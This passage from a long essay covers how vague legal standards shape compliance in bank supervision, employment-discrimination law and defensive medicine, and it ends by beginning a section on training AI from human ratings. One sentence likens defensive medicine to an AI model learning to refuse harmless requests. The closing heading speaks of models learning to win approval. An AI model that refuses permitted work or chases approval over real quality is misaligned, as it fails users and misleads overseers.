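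The rotation limits what a bank gains by moving. Suppose federal examiners downgrade 10 percent of the banks they visit and state examiners 5 percent. A national bank that moved to a state charter would cut its average risk by only a quarter, to 7.5 percent, even though state examiners are half as likely to downgrade it. This assumes that the OCC is as tough as the other federal agencies. Agarwal and colleagues did not study the OCC, because state examiners do not examine its banks.

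Supervisors also have a stake in the choice, because the OCC and most state agencies are funded largely by fees from the banks they supervise and lose income when a large bank leaves. In this they are like Klerman and Reilly's judges. The best-known American example is Countrywide, a mortgage lender that moved its bank from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, shortly before it nearly collapsed. In 2010 Congress abolished the thrift office and restricted charter changes by banks under a serious enforcement order, but a bank that expects such an order can still move before it receives it. Banks also change charter to save on fees, to gain legal powers or because they have merged, so a move is not in itself evidence of forum shopping.

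### Defining an unsafe practice

Giving examiners less room to differ also makes the choice of supervisor matter less. Federal agencies can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", but Congress never defined the phrase. For decades, regulators relied on a 1966 description, which covered imprudent conduct that could create an abnormal risk of loss. Under that wording, an examiner could object to weak controls long before they cost the bank any money.

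The OCC and the FDIC proposed a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice" in October 2025 and adopted it in August 2026, effective November 2. Under the new definition, the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already caused harm or be likely, if it continues, to materially harm the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026). The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) also limits the use of "matters requiring attention", the written criticisms that examiners tell a bank's management to address. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, but it has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC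 Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Banks had complained for years about inconsistent examinations and about criticism that had little to do with financial risk, according to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine. A bank can rarely risk falling out with its examiner, so it may spend heavily to fix a problem that was unlikely to hurt it. *Bank Supervision*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, argues that the rule should reduce overreach, make treatment more consistent and lower these costs, but warns that its success will depend on how the agencies carry it out.

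The main argument against the rule is that banks often look healthy until shortly before they fail, so an examiner who has to show that material harm is likely may be unable to act in time to prevent it. Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve, in its own review, counted 31 open supervisory findings at the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. Critics can say that examiners saw problems early and needed to push harder, while supporters can say that examiners wrote up so many problems that they did not concentrate on the one that mattered, the bank's exposure to rising interest rates.

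One examiner might reply that the second reading is only partly reassuring, since nobody could be sure in 2021 that interest rates would rise so fast.

The definition is still a standard. A bank can now argue that harm is possible but not likely, or likely but not material. The phrase "generally accepted standards" also gives weight to what banks already do, so a risky practice may become harder to criticise as more banks adopt it.

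State examiners applying state law do not have to use the new definition. If it leads federal examiners to downgrade fewer banks, the gap that Agarwal and colleagues measured will shrink, and the two groups will look more consistent. In that case, federal examiners may have stopped raising trivial objections or started missing serious problems, and only later bank failures would show which.

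## Employment discrimination: how employers shaped what courts accept as compliance

American employers' usual practice has affected what counts as obeying discrimination law, just as banks' usual practice can affect what counts as unsafe. Few employers were trying to change the law, and they did not need to bribe or lobby a judge.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex, but only in very general terms. It does not tell a company how to choose whom to promote or how to show that it chose fairly. Discrimination is also hard to see, because a manager who passes over a woman for promotion rarely writes down why. Courts usually have to infer the reason from indirect evidence, and employers like to have some of that evidence ready before anyone sues.

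### From the personnel office to the courtroom

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley, developed a theory of how employers responded to this, which she set out in a series of articles and her book *Working Law* (2016). She called the theory legal endogeneity because employers supply much of the meaning of the law that regulates them.

The process starts with employers who do not know what the law requires. They write anti-discrimination policies, open equal opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures, partly to show that they take the law seriously. Some of these reduce discrimination, but a company can have the policy and the office without changing whom it hires or promotes. Edelman calls this symbolic compliance.

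Personnel professionals then carry the measures from one company to another. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* (2018), his review of the book, the Harvard sociologist Frank Dobbin says that executives understand little of the legal detail, so personnel managers and diversity consultants can exaggerate the risk and sell more protection against it. Employers' lawyers recommend the same measures and cite them in court when an employee sues. Dobbin describes how judges came to accept grievance procedures in harassment cases. At first they mentioned one in an occasional decision. Later they treated having one as relevant, though not enough to clear the employer, and in 1998 the Supreme Court accepted it as part of a defence, which gave every employer a better reason to set one up.

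Some of this influence is deliberate. Employees sue a large company often, so its lawyers can settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one. A fired worker usually sues once and has no use for a precedent. But most of the process needs no strategy. No single company could have changed the legal requirement by itself, just as no small bank could in Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser's model. Employers as a group changed it because so many were taking the same advice.

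*Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's book to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that contribute to this: the law is ambiguous, nobody has a clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries such as lawyers interpret the law for those who must obey it. Financial firms can therefore lobby before Congress passes a law and still influence it afterwards.

### A thousand opinions

In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. According to a later article on the same sample, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), the researchers took every fiftieth opinion in the legal database Westlaw, including unreported ones. They trained law students to record how each judge treated 45 kinds of structure, from anti-harassment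 policies to plans for layoffs.

The students noted whether a judge mentioned a structure and whether the judge considered it relevant to discrimination. They also noted deference, which meant the judge took the structure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether it was any good.

In 1984, for example, an appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination against a hospital, partly because the man the hospital had dismissed never used its grievance procedure. The personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". The hospital said it had been cutting staff, and the court did not question this, although he was the only person to lose his job. In a case decided in 2000, the employer's policy required staff to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the problem but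 ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Other judges examined how employers applied their rules in practice. One woman won her case against a power company that had refused to promote her because of its rule against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there.

District courts, which hear cases first, deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when they had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent.

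More employers had these structures in 1999 than in 1970, so the share of opinions with deference would probably have risen even if judges had treated each structure as before. Edelman and colleagues analysed individual structures instead of whole opinions, which should partly solve this problem. Some of what the students coded as deference by judges may also have come from lawyers who did poor work or who had themselves come to believe in the procedures. American judges mostly decide the arguments the parties put to them, so if an employee's lawyer never claimed that a grievance procedure was a sham, the judge had little reason to investigate it.

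### Winning with a policy that nobody examined

Krieger and colleagues then compared deference with case outcomes. Employees won at least something in 43 percent of the opinions. The table converts the main regression results into chances of winning something, for an employee who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance.

| What the judge did with one structure | Average number per opinion | Employee's chance of at least a partial win |
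|---|---|---|
| Deferred to it | 0.40 | 25% |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 0.22 | 23% |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 0.20 | 99% |

Employees fared almost as badly when the judge had not examined the employer's policy as when the judge had examined and approved it. When judges did examine policies, they found nearly half of them inadequate. If the unexamined policies were similarly weak, many employers won with the help of a policy that would have failed closer scrutiny. The unexamined policies may have been better, though, since lawyers and judges probably look hardest at procedures that seem defective.

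Deference was, if anything, more strongly linked to employees losing when the judge was liberal. Liberal judges generally ruled for employees more often than conservative judges did, but this gap disappeared when they deferred. In the regression, each structure that a fairly liberal judge deferred to was associated with an 80 percent reduction in the employee's odds of winning something, compared with about 50 percent for a fairly conservative judge. Krieger and colleagues suggest that liberal judges may be more impressed by the trappings of due process. However, the difference between the two reductions is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance in a smaller set of cases where the overall link between deference and losing holds up.

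It is harder to tell whether deference made employees lose. Judges write their opinions after deciding who should win, so a judge who has already concluded that an employee has no case might mention the company's policy without examining it.

Krieger and colleagues offer two replies. The link remains when they compare opinions by the same judge, so it does not arise because pro-employer judges defer more. It also remains when the employer asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on a claim of intentional discrimination, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. A judge inventing a justification would be unlikely to choose one that breaks this rule so openly, so the researchers think judges often do not notice they are making an inference.

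This is a reasonable argument against deliberate excuse-making, but it does not deal with weak cases. The same judge will see some employees with strong evidence and some with almost none, and may write less about the policy when the evidence is weak because the policy would not affect the outcome. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate the effect of deference. Krieger and colleagues reply that their theory does not depend on the direction of causation, because employers who read these opinions will conclude that a policy protects them, whatever made the judge rule that way.

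Few lawsuits end in an opinion on the merits. Eisenberg, a legal scholar, reproduces figures on 1,672 federal employment discrimination cases from 1988 to 2003. The parties settled 58 percent of them, courts dismissed 19 percent, and employees lost 18 percent at summary judgment. Only 6 percent reached trial, and employees won 32 of those 100 trials. If employers settle when the evidence against them is strong, judges write about weaker claims, and ruling for the employer will more often be correct. But an employer's policy can also discourage an employee from pursuing a good claim, in which case no opinion mentions the policy. Dobbin reports that, in Edelman's data, employees' own lawyers advised clients to drop their suits when the employer could point to a diversity programme.

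### The Supreme Court adopts the practice

Kimberly Ellerth resigned from Burlington Industries and told the company three weeks later that she had left because of her supervisor's harassment. As Marshall recounts in *Idle Rights* (2005), she had confided in her husband, her parents, colleagues and clients, and had once confronted the supervisor.

In 1998 the Supreme Court used her case and another, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, to settle when an employer is liable for harassment by a supervisor. Some lower courts had held employers liable automatically, while others had required evidence that the employer knew. An anti-harassment policy had reduced the employer's liability in some regions and made no difference in others.

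Ryb (2026) explains in *The Privatization of Sexual Harassment Adjudication and the Eclipse of Civil Rights* that the Court's answer is to presume the employer liable. If the harassment led to a firing, demotion or similar action, the employer has no defence. Otherwise, it can escape liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities the employer provided or to avoid the harm in some other way.

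Many commentators expected this to help employees, since it presumed that the employer was liable. But most employers already had much of what they needed. By 1997, 95 percent of American companies had a grievance procedure for harassment and 75 percent had mandatory training for all employees, according to Dobbin and Kalev (2020) in the *Harvard Business Review*. The Court said it wanted to encourage employers to create grievance procedures, though few companies lacked one by then.

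This order of events fits Edelman's theory well, because the practice was almost universal before it became doctrine. It does not prove the theory, because some lower courts had given employers credit for a policy before 1998, and companies may have been following those courts as much as leading them. For *Working Law*, Edelman added opinions from 2004, 2009 and 2014 to her sample, all from well after the Supreme Court's decisions. Any deference to complaint procedures in these later harassment cases is harder to interpret, because the Court had by then told judges to consider those procedures.

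### Reasonable care as a checklist

In Ryb's account, courts have turned the "reasonable care" standard into something close to a checklist. They generally accept a policy that describes the forbidden conduct, lists people to complain to (including someone other than the harasser) and provides a complaint procedure. They do not require training or ask whether the policy reduces harassment. In 2011 an appeals court accepted a policy in the middle of a fifty-page handbook, although numerous employees did not know it existed. The employer's response to a complaint does not have to stop the harassment, as long as it was reasonably calculated to do so.

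Published decisions have turned this standard into a rule, as Cohen expects them to do in tax, but here the content of the rule came largely from the employers it binds. A company can satisfy it by having a written policy and changing nothing else.

Courts have been stricter with employees. They usually ask only whether the employee complained through the employer's procedure, and they have held that waiting two or three months to complain is unreasonable. They do not accept a general fear of retaliation as an excuse. Yet a report for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, found that about 70 percent of people who experienced harassment never talked to a supervisor, manager or union representative about it. Fear of retaliation may be reasonable, since Dobbin notes that nearly half of the people who take discrimination complaints to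 the EEOC also allege retaliation.

Tristana Hunt worked the night shift at a Wal-Mart in Illinois and said an assistant manager had made sexual comments and touched her for months. She waited four months to report him because he had the power to fire her. The store manager interviewed only the two of them, found the complaint unsubstantiated because no witness supported it, and had the assistant manager repeat the company's training. Another employee had complained about the same man the year before, and Wal-Mart had responded with written warnings and a move to the night shift. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled for Wal-Mart, citing its policy, its prompt investigation and Hunt's delay.

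Ryb objects to such cases mainly because the employer's personnel department has in effect decided the claim. A court that asks only whether the company investigated promptly will rarely disagree with what the investigation found. This goes further than the capture of bank supervisors, because here one of the parties judges the claim.

Nobody has comprehensive figures on how often the defence succeeds. Ryb found that courts granted or upheld summary judgment because of it in ten cases in 2024 alone. These cases show that the defence is still in regular use, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of cases in which employers tried it and failed.

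### When a procedure is evidence

Judges cannot directly observe a manager's motives, so it may be sensible to treat a fair procedure as a sign of a fair decision. That sign is less reliable when many unfair employers also have fair procedures.

Suppose that 20 percent of the decisions employees challenge are discriminatory. While grievance procedures are new, perhaps 60 percent of the employers who decided fairly have one, and 20 percent of those who discriminated. A judge who learns that an employer has a procedure should then lower the chance of discrimination from 20 percent to about 8. Once nearly everyone has a procedure, say 98 percent of the fair employers and 94 percent of the others, the chance falls only to 19 percent, and the judge has learned almost nothing. (A company without a procedure, however, now looks very suspicious, with a 43 percent chance of having discriminated. No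 employer will want to be that company.)

Ryb cites an estimate that 98 percent of American employers now have a sexual harassment policy. Inferring fairness from procedure was therefore probably least reliable in the 1990s, just when judges did it most often. This is a better reason than the regression to doubt the deference, because it does not depend on which way causation ran.

The harassment defence has a different justification, because the Supreme Court meant it to encourage employers to prevent harassment. A procedure that prevents harassment is worth rewarding even if every company has one. On this view, the defence is justified only if the procedures work.

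The evidence on whether these programmes prevent harassment is mostly discouraging. The EEOC report concluded in 2016 that much of the training of the previous 30 years had not worked to prevent it. Dobbin and Kalev studied how the number of women managers changed after companies introduced harassment programmes, reasoning that an effective programme should lead fewer of them to leave because of harassment. In a 2019 paper that Ryb quotes, they wrote that grievance procedures and training "may be managerial snake oil". The number of women managers is an indirect measure, and a company may introduce a programme because it already has a problem, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. But harassment is even harder to count, since most victims do not report it.

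In research by Dobbin, Kalev and Erin Kelly that Krieger and colleagues summarise, women and minorities gained more management jobs where companies had concrete goals and someone held them to account. Diversity training and networking programmes did little, and sometimes seemed to do harm. The most common measures are therefore not the most effective, and Dobbin argues that employers keep them because they work in court.

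He calls the evidence for Edelman's claims "overwhelming". That seems fair for her claim that courts came to accept employers' own measures as a sign of compliance. Her claim that those measures achieve little is less settled and rests partly on Dobbin's own research. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), another essay on the book, accepts the theory but argues that management's version of compliance does not always harm equality, though market and legal pressures often make it do so.

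### Asking for results

Some critics of the defence would make employers liable for supervisors' harassment whatever their policies. Others would keep the defence but require employers to prove that their policies are effective. Supporters of the defence, such as the legal scholar Richard Thompson Ford, reply that no company can prevent every unwelcome pass or off-color joke, and that a company that tries may end up policing legitimate speech.

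Requiring employers to prove that their policies work would deal with the problem most directly, because the test would be whether the law's purpose was met, not whether the paperwork was in place. But employers would need something to measure, and the number of complaints would be a poor choice because it falls both when harassment falls and when employees learn that complaining doesn't help. The results of an anonymous staff survey, run by someone the company does not pay, would be harder to improve without improving the workplace.

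## Medical negligence: doing more than the law asks

An employer that is unsure what a court will accept can copy other employers' policies, and a doctor with the same doubt can order another scan. The scan may find something. Even if it doesn't, the doctor can cite it if the patient later sues over a failure to investigate.

The law of negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by taking less than reasonable care. In a malpractice case, a judge or jury decides what reasonable care was, usually after hearing other doctors testify about what a competent doctor would have done. No statute specifies how many tests a patient with chest pain should have, so a doctor who sends the patient home may learn only in court whether that was reasonable.

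Like Schwartz (1998) in *Legal Error*, economists usually read the standard to mean that care is reasonable when it minimizes the sum of its cost and the harm that remains. A $200 scan is worth ordering if it prevents more than $200 of expected harm. Defensive medicine is care that doctors give mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, with little expected benefit for the patient.

### The discount and the safety margin

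Richard Craswell and John Calfee studied people who know they must take reasonable care but don't know how much care a court will require. They discussed the legal side in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and published a formal model in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In the model, uncertainty has two opposing effects.

One effect is that people discount the harm they might cause by the chance that they won't be held liable. Suppose that slowing down costs a driver $4 in lost time and prevents $6 of expected harm to other people. The driver ought to slow down. But if a court would hold the driver liable only half the time, slowing down saves the driver only $3 in expected damages, which is less than the $4 it costs, so the driver doesn't slow down.

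The other effect is that people have a reason to leave a safety margin by taking more care than is worthwhile. Extra care reduces the chance that the court finds the defendant at fault. A defendant who is not at fault pays nothing, even for harm that happened anyway, so a little more care can help them avoid paying any damages.

Suppose a hospital spends x thousand dollars on precautions for some procedure, and the expected harm to patients is then 100/(1 + x) thousand dollars. Spending nothing leaves $100,000 of expected harm. The combined cost of precautions and expected harm is lowest at x = 9, where it is $19,000. If the hospital knew that the court's threshold was $9,000, it would spend exactly that and owe nothing.

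Now let the threshold be normally distributed around 9. If the hospital falls below it, the hospital pays for the whole harm, so its expected cost is

x + [100/(1 + x)] × P(threshold is above x).

| Standard deviation of the threshold | Cost at x = 7 | at x = 8.5 | at x = 9 | at x = 10.6 | Cheapest x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.22 | 15.78 | 14.00 | 11.07 | about 10.6 |
| 10 | 14.24 | 13.97 | 14.00 | 14.36 | about 8.5 |
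| 30 | 13.58 | 13.83 | 14.00 | 14.73 | about 7 |

At x = 9, the threshold is equally likely to be above or below the hospital's level of care, so the cost is 9 + 10 × 0.5 = 14 in every row.

When the standard deviation is 1, raising spending on care from 9 to 10.6 cuts the hospital's chance of liability from 50 percent to 5.5 percent. The remaining harm is 100/11.6 = 8.62, so expected damages are 5.5 percent of that, or 0.47. The hospital spends 1.6 more on care and saves about 4.5 in expected damages.

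When the standard deviation is 10, the same extra spending cuts the chance of liability only to 44 percent and reduces expected damages by about 1.2, which is less than it costs. Cutting spending to 8.5 saves 0.5 and raises expected damages by slightly less. When the standard deviation is 30, the hospital can cut spending to 7, which saves 2 while expected damages rise from 5 to 6.58.

The hospital takes too much care when the standard deviation is below about 8 and too little when it is above that. At x = 9, another unit of care costs 1 and prevents 1 of harm, of which the hospital counts only half. The unit also reduces the chance of liability by about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation. Because the harm at stake is 10, that reduction is worth about 4 divided by the standard deviation to the hospital. The two benefits add up to the cost of 1 when the standard deviation is about 8. Care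 peaks at about 11.2, when the standard deviation is around 2.5.

The hospital does too little only when the standard is very vague, since a standard deviation of 8 is almost as large as the level of care itself. Schwartz also concludes, in general terms, that parties will usually take too much care unless adjudicators' views vary a great deal.

The court in this example is as likely to ask for too little as for too much. If the standard deviation is 5, the court can bring the hospital back to 9 by cutting the payment by 23 percent. If the standard deviation is 30, the payment needs to rise by 58 percent. According to *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), the working-paper version of the model, earlier writers seemed to think that such errors would cancel out, and they advised lawmakers to divide the penalty by the chance of punishment, which would double it in both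 cases.

### Balls that clear the fence

The safety margin is valuable because a hospital that falls below the threshold pays for the whole harm. The legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady objected that negligent people should pay only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. Schwartz retells Kahan's example, in which someone must build a fence to protect passers-by from cricket balls. The best height is ten feet, but the courts mistakenly demand eleven.

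If a court requires an eleven-foot fence, a builder who stops at ten feet is negligent. But the builder pays only for damage from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, because higher balls would have cleared the taller fence too. Since ten feet is the best height, that damage is less than the extra foot of fence would cost, so the builder stays at ten.

The overcompliance also disappears under this rule in Calfee and Craswell's own equations. The discount on harm remains, so uncertainty can only lead to too little care. In the hospital example with a standard deviation of 1, the cheapest level of care falls from 10.6 to about 8.1.

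Which version describes medicine better probably depends on the injury. If a doctor skips a scan and misses a tumour that nobody could have treated, the omission did not cause the death. But a court may be unable to tell whether earlier treatment would have worked. Schwartz thinks courts in such cases often ignore causation and make the defendant pay for the whole injury, which brings back the incentive to do too much.

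Overcompliance also requires that people can choose how much to do. Some economists model compliance as a yes-or-no decision. In that model, people comply less both when courts fail to punish violators and when they punish people who complied. If courts punish 70 percent of violators and, by mistake, 10 percent of people who complied, complying lowers the chance of punishment by 60 percentage points, instead of the 100 it would be without mistakes. Nobody in this model can lower their risk further by doing more than the law requires. Doctors usually can, because there is nearly always another test they could order.

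### Moving the threshold in a laboratory

Schwartz complained in 1998 that hardly anyone had evidence on how often courts make these errors or how people respond to them. Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested the response in a laboratory experiment in Jena, Germany. Participants chose how much of an activity to do without knowing exactly where the limit would fall, and the researchers varied the range of possible limits.

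As the range grew, activity first fell below the efficient level and then rose above it, which is the U shape the model predicts. (In the hospital example, less activity corresponds to more care, so care rises and then falls.) People overcomplied only when the limit varied a little. As it varied more, fewer people chose the efficient level.

Even the smallest amount of variation made individual choices erratic, so the standard stopped coordinating people's behaviour. This result fits the model less well, because the hospital in the example always finds the cheapest level of care, which real people apparently don't do.

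The experiment is good evidence that people respond to an uncertain threshold in roughly the predicted direction, but weaker evidence about vague law. Participants moved a slider and saw the payoffs for each position in numbers and on a graph, so they knew the odds. A doctor has to guess them, and has heard more about colleagues who were sued than about those who weren't. The task is also so abstract that, as Baker and Raskolnikov (2017) point out in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, it could equally represent a clear speed limit enforced with a faulty radar gun.

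The source of the uncertainty does seem to matter. In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, Feldman and Teichman (2009) gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of one hypothetical scenario, all with the same expected sanction. Students were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise than when it was clear but imperfectly enforced. Perhaps an imprecise law makes it easier for people to believe they aren't really breaking it.

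This seems to conflict with the lease experiments, where finance chiefs were more cautious under the vaguer standard. But those experiments did not hold the expected sanction fixed, so the finance chiefs may have thought that a vague standard exposed them to more trouble. The students also answered questions about an imagined case and faced no risk themselves.

### Patients who cannot sue

Research on doctors has mostly measured what happens when lawsuits become less threatening. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan used the records of nearly all elderly patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme, who were in hospital with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. They compared trends in states that had recently changed their malpractice laws with trends in states that had not.

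Reforms that directly limited liability, such as caps on damages, reduced hospital spending over the following year by 5 to 9 percent. Deaths and serious complications hardly changed. Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, puts the cost of the extra treatment at more than $500,000 for each additional patient still alive after a year. Spending fell more for patients who had not had a heart attack, whose need for intensive treatment was probably less clear. Indirect limits on liability made no substantial difference.

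However, states do not adopt reforms at random, and a state that caps damages may be changing in other ways. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a cleaner comparison that Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found in the US military. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital under contract. Their dependents can generally sue in either place, as can retired personnel.

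Military and civilian hospitals differ in more than whether active-duty patients can sue, so Frakes and Gruber used other patients to measure the remaining differences. Suppose, using invented figures, that treatment costs 12 percent less on base for active-duty patients and 7 percent less for everyone else. The 5-point gap would be the effect of immunity from lawsuits. The researchers also studied base hospital closures, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

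The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Both methods showed about 5 percent less inpatient care when patients could not sue. Diagnostic testing fell by 22 percent. The researchers found no sign of more deaths or readmissions, but they did not consider this conclusive.

The bar on suits comes from *Feres*, a 1950 Supreme Court case, and *The Feres Doctrine, Part II* (2025) describes how far it reaches. In one case, a court used it to reject a claim for a child born with catastrophic injuries after negligent care of the mother, an Air Force officer, although civilian parents could have sued. The savings in the military study came from taking away a right that some patients badly needed.

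Complete immunity reduced spending by no more than caps on damages had, which is a little surprising. This may be because service members are young and healthy, while an elderly heart patient gives a worried doctor many more things to check. Pay may matter too, since military doctors are more often on a salary and earn nothing extra from another test. *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, concludes that defensive medicine exists but has a limited effect on American health spending.

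Findings on state reforms have become more mixed since 1996. Some studies found less use of scans and X-rays after reform, while others found no difference in Medicare costs, according to *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*, a study of patients who had fainted. It cites an estimate that defensive medicine costs $55 billion a year, lower than earlier estimates.

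Doctors can also protect themselves by doing less, much as an AI model can learn to refuse harmless requests. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* notes that some avoid high-risk patients or refuse to perform risky procedures. If a cap on damages makes these doctors willing to operate again, spending goes up. A study that looks only at total spending could then find no effect even though doctors had changed their behaviour in both directions. Defensive medicine also harms the patients whom nobody will operate on, and that harm does not appear in a hospital's bills.

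### Liability without vagueness

These studies varied how much a doctor stood to lose under the standard, or whether the doctor could lose anything, but none varied how vague the standard was.

This limits their value as evidence against standards. Suppose the law replaced "reasonable care" with a precise list of scans for each complaint. Some would be of little use, but doctors would order them anyway to avoid liability. If doctors then became immune, they would order fewer scans and spending would fall, as it did in the military hospitals. So we cannot tell from the 5 percent how much of the extra care comes from vagueness and how much from liability of any kind.

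The studies also cannot show that doctors were doing more than the law required. Extra tests with no visible benefit exceed reasonable care as an economist defines it, but courts learn what is reasonable largely from other doctors. If most doctors order a scan because they are afraid of being sued, an expert can truthfully testify that competent doctors order it, and the next doctor has to order it too. Each doctor is then only meeting the legal standard, which the profession's own caution has raised. Employers' policies became part of discrimination law in a similar way, except that the resulting requirement was easy to meet.

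Insurance is another possible cause. Kessler argues that even a perfectly functioning liability system could produce too much care, because health insurance pays for most of the tests. In the hospital example with a standard deviation of 10, the cheapest level of care was 8.5. If insurers paid four-fifths of the cost of care and the hospital still paid all the damages, it would be 17.7, even though the law would be just as vague. Doctors' own malpractice insurance works in the opposite direction, since it covers most of the damages, but it does not make up for the time and worry of a lawsuit.

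The figures Kessler cites on malpractice claims also make it less obvious that vagueness causes the excess care. Only 1 in 15 patients injured by negligence received compensation, and five-sixths of the cases that received it showed no evidence of negligence. If compensation depends so little on the care given, another scan adds little protection, and the model would predict too little care. Doctors order the scan anyway, which suggests that it costs them almost nothing or that they overestimate how much it protects them.

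A better test would keep damages and insurance the same and change only the standard. A state could let half its hospitals use a published list of tests as a complete defence, leave the others under "reasonable care", and compare both testing and patients' health. If doctors with the list ordered fewer tests and their patients did as well, vagueness would be a cause of defensive medicine. If they ordered everything on the list whether or not the patient needed it, the state would have replaced one kind of waste with another. *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* reports 2018 experiments in which specific instructions improved people's work on an editing task for which they needed guidance, but people doing that task don't face malpractice suits.

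### Why firms want clearer law

Vague law can also cost people money without changing what they do. Baker and Raskolnikov explain this by "targeted enforcement," in which an agency is more likely to pursue a violation the further the conduct falls short of what the law demands. Their example is a livestock farm that faces heavier regulation if an agency decides it is a "significant contributor" of pollution.

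Suppose the agency will require the farm to capture either 40 or 60 percent of its waste, with equal probability, and the farm captures 50 percent. Each percentage point of shortfall adds one percentage point to the chance of a $1 million sanction. The farm faces no sanction if the requirement is 40 percent, and a 10 percent chance of one if it is 60 percent. Its expected sanction is therefore half of 10 percent of $1 million, or $50,000.

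Suppose the law becomes vaguer, so that the requirement will be either 30 or 70 percent. The farm gains nothing if the requirement is 30 percent, because it would already have met a 40 percent requirement. If the requirement is 70 percent, its shortfall is twice what it was under the stricter requirement before. Its expected sanction therefore rises to $100,000.

But the farm has no reason to capture more waste. In both cases, capturing another percentage point reduces the expected sanction by $5,000, so if 50 percent was the best choice before, it still is. Someone who looked only at pollution would see no effect from the extra vagueness, even though the farm was $50,000 worse off. In more complicated examples the farm would adjust its efforts somewhat, but Baker and Raskolnikov show that it would still lose overall. The same is true if the agency punishes every violation but sets a larger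 fine for a larger shortfall.

Without either kind of graduation, more vagueness does not always raise the hospital's lowest possible cost. That cost was 9 under a known threshold, 11.07 with a standard deviation of 1 and 13.97 with one of 10, but it fell to 13.58 with one of 30. A very vague standard gave the hospital a good chance of escaping liability with less care.

Firms often say they want clarity. Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which three-quarters said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. This fits the theory, although respondents didn't have to pay higher taxes to say so. Baker and Raskolnikov acknowledge that managers may also simply dislike risk, but they argue that a firm that didn't dislike risk would have the same preference.

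They find the opposite when a firm has to ask permission first. A cautious zoning board might approve a building only if it clears the standard comfortably, so it would refuse a borderline one. If the standard becomes vaguer, the board is more likely to decide that the law requires very little and approve the building. It is also more likely to decide that the law requires a great deal, but then it refuses a building it would have refused anyway. The applicant gains from vagueness because only one of the two extremes changes the outcome, which is also why the farm loses from it.

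A vague standard may benefit society even when it costs defendants money. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, consider people whose costs of care are above or below average. If one hospital can buy precautions at half the usual price and another has to pay double, the best levels of care are about 13.1 and 6.1. If both know that the threshold is 9, both will choose 9, because the first gains nothing by doing more and the second would owe full damages if it did less. If the threshold is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5, they choose about 13.2 and 6.9. Each is then much closer to its best level, even though the court doesn't know either hospital's costs.

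## Human ratings as a training signal: models that learn to win approval

A hospital can go years without a lawsuit, so it has to guess what a court would accept. But an AI model in training is rated on almost everything it produces, and the training procedure keeps adjusting the model to make high ratings more likely. Developers adopted this method because, like lawmakers who adopt standards, they could recognise what they wanted but could not write it down.

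The older method is to write a reward function, a formula that scores a system's behaviour, and let the training procedure search for behaviour that scores highly. This works well for a game with points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks with no obvious formula, because the formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings. A formula that rewarded a bare table might produce a robot that pushes the plates onto the floor.

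Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare behaviours instead. A contractor watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 pieces of feedback, which took a person less than an hour to give. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, but the backflip it produced was less elegant.

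### From comparisons to a score

The robot practised for about 70 hours while learning its backflip, far more than anyone wanted to watch. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict which clip a person would choose, and the reward model scored the rest. It gives each clip or answer a number r, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two such numbers into a probability:

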